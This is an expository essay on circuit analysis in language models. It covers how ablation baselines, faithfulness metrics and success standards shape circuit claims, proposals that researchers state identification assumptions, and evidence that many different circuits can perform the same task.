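Zhang and colleagues found that, on ARC Challenge in Gemma-2, a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct choices but only 54.4 per cent of its errors. Part of the gap on such tasks arises because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. In Llama-3.1, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.0 per cent of all correct choices, 54.9 per cent of errors, and 46.7 per cent of the correct choices that were as close as the errors. This is another reason for caution, because average faithfulness, the basis of both MIB metrics, does not separate these cases.

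Mueller and colleagues describe a benchmark as "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". Someone may reject that claim, for instance because it assumes that each task has one minimal circuit, and still accept that the ranking is correct by the benchmark's own criteria.

### Stating the assumptions

Disclosure lets researchers choose their baseline but requires them to explain what their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study neural networks should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which their data support a causal claim, as economists are expected to do. They complain that researchers often report that a circuit is faithful, or that ablating it has an effect, as though this alone established the causal claim.

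In May 2026 they published an audit of ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods:

- None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part, and four did not state any.
- None tested whether its causal claim could be false in the sense that Lin and Liu require, though three partly examined how sensitive it was.
- Five used a measure such as faithfulness in place of stated assumptions, three did so in part, and two kept the two things separate.

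One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they don't claim that these proportions hold for the whole field. In a follow-up, two coders reviewed 30 papers, and again neither found a dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 papers used a measure in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't normally include a section on assumptions. The smaller audit covered the main texts, so it is better evidence on that point. The coders also agreed on only 57 per cent of papers when judging how far each disclosed its assumptions.

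Lin and Liu propose that authors should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only reporting an association;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how sensitive the conclusions are to it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if a key assumption failed.

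They apply this format to Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification. In this format, the study would list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway involved in the task, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the concern about parallel pathways. This is unfair, because Wang and colleagues reported that backup heads take over when the name movers are knocked out. The format would still have helped, because readers who saw the second assumption on a numbered list would have noticed at once that the study's own results contradict it, and that knocking out the name movers alone underestimates their role.

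These three assumptions do not mention the baseline, so a paper could follow the example exactly without saying what replaced the ablated activations. Circuit studies need a fourth assumption, that the replacement removes the information in question without adding false information or disturbing anything else. In Li and Janson's terms, the measured damage should come from deletion. Authors could test this by comparing their baseline with the optimal constant, or with a second prompt that changes only the relevant information. None of the five requirements covers how many baselines the authors tried before choosing one, although readers need to know this to judge a result that holds under only one baseline.

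Lin and Liu recognize that such sections could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and tests instead of checking that the section exists. Authors can also avoid the requirement by describing their findings without causal language. That would be a loss if they had good causal evidence, but at least readers would not mistake an association for a cause.

### Matching claims to evidence

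In *Position*, an unrelated paper from February, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the research question. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that would reveal this quantity. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that the evidence does not distinguish. With X-Proportion, for example, anyone who has tried only resample ablation on the positional edge cannot distinguish "the head uses positions" from "the head ignores positions", so both are in the same equivalence class.

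Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Claims on the lowest rung are about which things occur together, those on the middle rung are about what happens when somebody intervenes, and those on the highest are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit supports a claim on the middle rung, about the effect of "the chosen ablation" on the prompts tested. It does not establish that this is *the* circuit for the behaviour, because other circuits might produce the same behaviour.

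Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording goes further than the evidence. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99, or 53.5 per cent, used language that could suggest a higher rung than the method supports. That share falls to 47 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as naming conventions. In the 16 papers on circuit discovery, the average share was 64 per cent. Language models annotated the claims, and a human check of 43 found that 84 per cent needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figures concern wording and should not be taken as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

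Stating a claim relative to a baseline already follows much of what they recommend. By their scale, "These heads are necessary for naming the indirect object" goes beyond the evidence, while "Replacing these heads with their averages over ABC prompts lowers the logit difference on these templates" stays on the middle rung. The boundary between the middle and highest rungs is less sharp for neural networks than for patients or economies, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation. But the researcher still has to specify the replacement value, and the answer to "what would have happened without this head?" depends on that choice.

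Disclosing the baseline makes studies easier to compare, since readers can convert some effects from one baseline to another, but studies with different baselines still measure different quantities.

### The limits of a convention

The strongest argument for a shared convention is that it limits selective reporting. In the earlier example of a researcher who tries ten baselines and reports whichever shows an effect, fixing the baseline in advance would reduce the share of irrelevant heads that look important from about 65 per cent to 10 per cent. The convention would help in this way even if the chosen baseline were not the best one.

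A shared convention can also make everyone miss the same thing. If all circuit researchers used resample ablation with strings of equal length, they would agree that X-Proportion's positional edge is not in the circuit, and none would learn how the head selects the right letters. Similarly, if all biologists planted half of each line of plants in dry soil, they would agree on how much of the variation in height to attribute to differences between the lines, but their figure would be badly wrong for a farmer with mostly dry fields.

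Such a mistake is hard to notice when everyone follows the convention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* discounted the slight specialization for word frequency only after trying zero and mean ablation. If the field had allowed only resample ablation, the researchers would have had good reason to report it.

Two laboratories that agreed to use zeros as the replacement value could still report very different results if they retained different edges. In the same study, the three larger models kept between 35 and 90 per cent of their accuracy under zero ablation when the researchers retained every outgoing edge of the circuit's components. When they retained only the selected edges, accuracy was at most 0.5 per cent.

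A narrower convention is often enough. *Circuit Condensation* compares the sizes of circuits before and after extra training, using the same kind of replacement for both. Some of its circuits fail completely under mean ablation, but the comparison is still fair because the claim is about relative size under one stated method.

Benchmark organizers could reduce the risk of a shared blind spot by scoring each type of counterfactual separately. In multiple-choice tasks, swapping the answer symbols reveals different information from swapping the contents of the options, and MIB already includes some counterfactuals that change the symbols and others that change the order. Separate rankings would keep methods comparable and show which ones do well on only one kind of change.

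## Many circuits for one task under a fixed baseline

Two searches of one model could return different circuits even if they used the same baseline, prompts and metric, as happened with the copying circuits in Pythia. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that differ as much as possible. They were testing an assumption they see throughout circuit research, that a model performs each task through a single mechanism, or nearly so.

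### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small and used zeros as the baseline. They started from DiscoGP, a method that gives every edge an adjustable score and trains the scores until a small set of edges can do the task alone. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges. The search minimizes

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

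The four terms penalize errors on the task, large circuits, leftover edges that can still do the task, and edges from earlier circuits. The λs set the weight of each penalty.

For indirect object identification (IOI), the researchers found two circuits that chose the right name on every prompt. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, each about 4 per cent of the model. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either circuit, an overlap of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. When the researchers varied only the random starting point, without the penalty, two circuits overlapped by 0.185. With the penalty, the overlaps for eight other datasets, mostly tests of grammar, ranged from 0.051 to 0.110.

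The two IOI circuits differ mainly in their edges. Each contains about 70 per cent of the model's components, and the overlap between their components is 0.642. A researcher who compared only components would therefore report far more agreement than one who compared edges.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search to obtain 20 circuits:

| Search | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
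|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting points only | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| With the overlap penalty | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |

The 7,382 edges are about 23 per cent of the model's total. The other 77 per cent appeared in none of the circuits, even though the search favoured edges it had not used before. Twenty random sets of the same average size would have covered about 44 per cent. More searches would probably add more edges, but the gains were shrinking, from 736 new edges in the second circuit to 141 in the twentieth.

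The 11 shared edges also matter more than their number suggests, because they alone are enough to produce the right name over 90 per cent of the time. As with the shared core in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits that look very different can share their most useful part. Many of the other edges may contribute little, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some could be noise.

They nevertheless maintain that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their experiments do not establish this, because they tested each circuit with about 97 per cent of the model's edges set to zero. Such a test can show that a circuit is sufficient, but not that the intact model relies on it. The first two circuits may also not be independent. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, 1,193 of the second circuit's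 1,289 edges remained, yet accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or other edges interfere with it.

### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest subset that could still do the task. They found a chain of three edges that chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time with everything else set to zero:

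input → first MLP block → head 10.7 → output

The edge into head 10.7 supplies only the head's values, which are the information it copies, and not the queries and keys that determine where it attends.

They also removed these edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

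The effect of removing the middle edge depends on which other edges are present. Removing it from the intact model lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. If the first edge has already been removed, removing the middle edge lowers accuracy by 68.6 points, from 99.9 to 31.3 per cent. If the first and last edges have both been removed, the loss is only 0.2 points. In the three-edge circuit, the middle edge is necessary because without it no information from the prompt reaches the output.

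The baseline, metric and prompts are the same in all these cases. A complete claim that an edge or component matters must therefore also specify the state of the rest of the network. We can write this as

E_b(e | S) = m(S removed) − m(S and e removed)

where S is the set of edges already removed. The statement "this edge matters" leaves S out, just as it leaves out b.

The sharp drop after a second removal is hard to explain. Removing any one edge already breaks the chain, so a second removal can do more damage only through other routes. For example, once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the edge into that head can affect the answer only through the few components after the head. Someone should replicate this result before building a theory of redundancy on it.

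Chen and colleagues next tested whether a circuit could work without the three edges. Removing them from the circuits found earlier reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and new searches that excluded them never produced a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy. But when they searched separately on ABBA and BABA prompts, they found small, accurate circuits without any of the three edges. They conclude that the edges seem indispensable only when IOI is treated as one task.

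A simpler explanation is that a circuit for just one order can succeed by choosing a position. The answer is always the first name in ABBA prompts and always the second in BABA prompts, so the circuit doesn't have to detect which name occurs twice. The combined task rules out this shortcut, and on that task the three edges were necessary for every accurate circuit the researchers found.

A single task description can also cover several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task often fail on another. In one test, the model Qwen2.5-7B had to track which things belong together, and the variants differed in position. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, but those for the first and eighth positions overlapped by only 0.41. Two circuits found for such a task may therefore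 be circuits for two different tasks.

### Whether choosing between two names is enough

Chen and colleagues count a circuit as correct if it makes the right name more probable than the other name in the prompt. Guessing would succeed half the time, and neither name has to be a likely next word.

The three-edge circuit suggests that a circuit may need to do little to pass this test. Wang and colleagues had identified head 10.7 as one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the intact model. Such a head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. Without its usual queries and keys, it should attend about equally to every earlier position, and so suppress a name more if it occurs twice. If each occurrence lowers a name's logit by 1, "John" loses 2 and "Mary" loses 1. The circuit then ranks "Mary" above "John" while making both names less likely. This explanation is untested,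 but it fits the three edges, and the result would pass the test.

Chen and colleagues also varied the standard of success. They used Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, and replaced the remaining activations with ones from corrupted prompts. In one set of searches, the circuit had to favour the right name. In the other, it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The results for IOI were:

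| Standard | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Edges in all circuits | Edges in at least one | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 0.064 | 35 | 644 | 320 | 98.65% |
| Full output | 0.340 | 226 | 787 | 499 | 96.95% |

For docstrings, the lowest overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344 under the stricter standard. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from the permissive standard, but much remains. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.34 share only about half of their edges.

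The overlap may be higher because matching the full output excludes shortcuts, or because it adds edges that the model needs for general purposes, such as predicting a name at all. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, matching the full output would answer a broader question than the one Wang and colleagues asked, which was why the model ranks one name above the other. A stricter test of that original question could require the circuit to match the model's logit difference on each prompt.

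Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar dependence on the standard without relying on a search for alternative sets. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. He replaced the activations of 12 selected MLP neurons with those from a question about who the main character is, and the models then favoured "Simba". He did this for up to 11 questions in each of three small language models, measuring the effect of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons each time.

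Replacing all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer (a logit difference below 4), compared with 4 of the 13 where the difference was 4 or more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the study is small, but the pattern makes sense because more sets of neurons can reverse an answer when a small change is enough.

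### A proof that many circuits exist

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting multiple circuits. They assume that each edge adds a fixed contribution to the model's scores on a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sets of scores, at least two circuits must give the same scores. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If there are only 1,000 distinguishable sets of scores, at least 185 of those circuits must give the same set. If enough circuits give the same scores, some pair of them must also have few edges in common.

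This establishes only that the two circuits match each other. Faithfulness to the full model comes from the theorem's separate assumption that every circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. The assumption that contributions add up is also doubtful when a researcher removes 97 per cent of the edges from a network whose parts interact.

The counting argument is weaker for GPT-2 small than it appears. In the proof, an edge is a component's whole contribution to the running sum, so the model has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits, or about 10⁴⁷. If each prompt gives one score with 100 distinguishable values, then 24 prompts give 10⁴⁸ combinations of scores, more than the number of circuits. Two circuits may still match on all 24 prompts, but counting alone no longer guarantees it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of multiple circuits than the theorem is.

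### How the baseline affects the number of circuits

The order in which ACDC examines the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so Chen and colleagues varied it while keeping the same threshold for removing an edge. They did this under interchange (resample) ablation and under zero ablation:

| Baseline | Edges in all circuits | Edges in at least one | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
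| Interchange | 174 | 608 | 353 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 302 | 6,951 | 2,195 | 87.50% |

The edges found every time make up about half of the average circuit under interchange ablation, but only 14 per cent under zero ablation. The comparison is imperfect because the zero-ablation circuits are six times as large. Larger sets overlap more by chance, which should have raised their agreement, but they may also contain more edges that barely passed the threshold.

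A small example shows how the baseline can change the number of faithful circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals the input. The paper uses 0 as the baseline, and the table also includes 1 for comparison.

| Components kept | Outputs for inputs 0 and 1, baseline 0 | Outputs for inputs 0 and 1, baseline 1 |
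|---|---|---|
| A only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B only | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A and B | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Either component alone is a faithful circuit with a baseline of 0, but a baseline of 1 requires both. If the network instead output 1 only when both components were 1, these results would be reversed, so neither baseline is better in general at revealing redundancy. Taking the replacement value from a run on the opposite input would rule out the one-component circuits in both networks.

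### Whether the evidence must single out one circuit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a problem of identifiability, the statistical question of whether the available evidence can determine a unique answer. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The paper warns that methods for explaining neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

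To define identifiability, the paper specifies a set of questions about the model, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The average error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error. More data will not help if two explanations give equally good answers to every question, but different questions might.

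In the network with components A and B, a preference for small circuits leaves two candidates, one containing only A and the other only B, and does not decide between them. Further interventions can rule out both. If we set A to 1 regardless of the input, the network always outputs 1. Under the circuit containing only B, the output would still equal the input, which is wrong when the input is 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both components. In large networks, researchers usually do not know in advance which interventions will separate the alternatives.

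One response to this problem is the realist view that the network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should find it. The paper does not reject this view, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out the algorithm. Another response is to choose the simplest explanation. This helps when one is clearly simpler, but exhaustive studies of small networks have found many incompatible circuits that are both faithful and minimal.

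A pragmatist judges an explanation by its usefulness for a stated purpose. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) takes this approach to the part of a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. It aims to provide a minimal base to which researchers can add other circuits, so it needs only "a single (potentially not unique) subnetwork". Finding one circuit may not be enough for someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because the model may still produce it through another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to pragmatism but argues that useful explanations still need estimates of uncertainty and comparisons with suitable controls, such as randomized networks. Where several circuits fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them as candidates.

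Benchmarks can hide these alternatives. Chen and colleagues object to tests based on compiled models because these tests score a circuit by its similarity to one reference circuit. This criticism is fair if another circuit would work equally well under the same baseline. They also object that MIB rewards small circuits, as though there were a single essential core to find. This objection is weaker because MIB's main metrics compare faithfulness at each size, and two circuits with no edges in common can receive the same score.

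### Separating baselines from non-uniqueness

Another of Yavuz's experiments isolates the part of the trivialization objection that comes from baselines. He selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, while it answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent. Replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the activations hardly vary between questions. The two results are compatible if each is reported with its baseline.

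Stating the baseline does not help in cases like the Lion King question, where separate subsets of neurons could change the answer under a single baseline. It also does not determine which of Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits is *the* circuit for IOI. The problem here is the claim that there is only one circuit. A researcher can still truthfully say that a particular circuit is sufficient for a task under zero ablation, and this is informative because most sets of edges are not sufficient.

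Non-uniqueness would make circuit claims empty only if "this edge belongs to the circuit" meant "this edge belongs to some sufficient circuit". Almost every edge would then qualify, since the whole model is itself a sufficient circuit. The trivialization objection relies on the same substitution, replacing a specific baseline with "some baseline".
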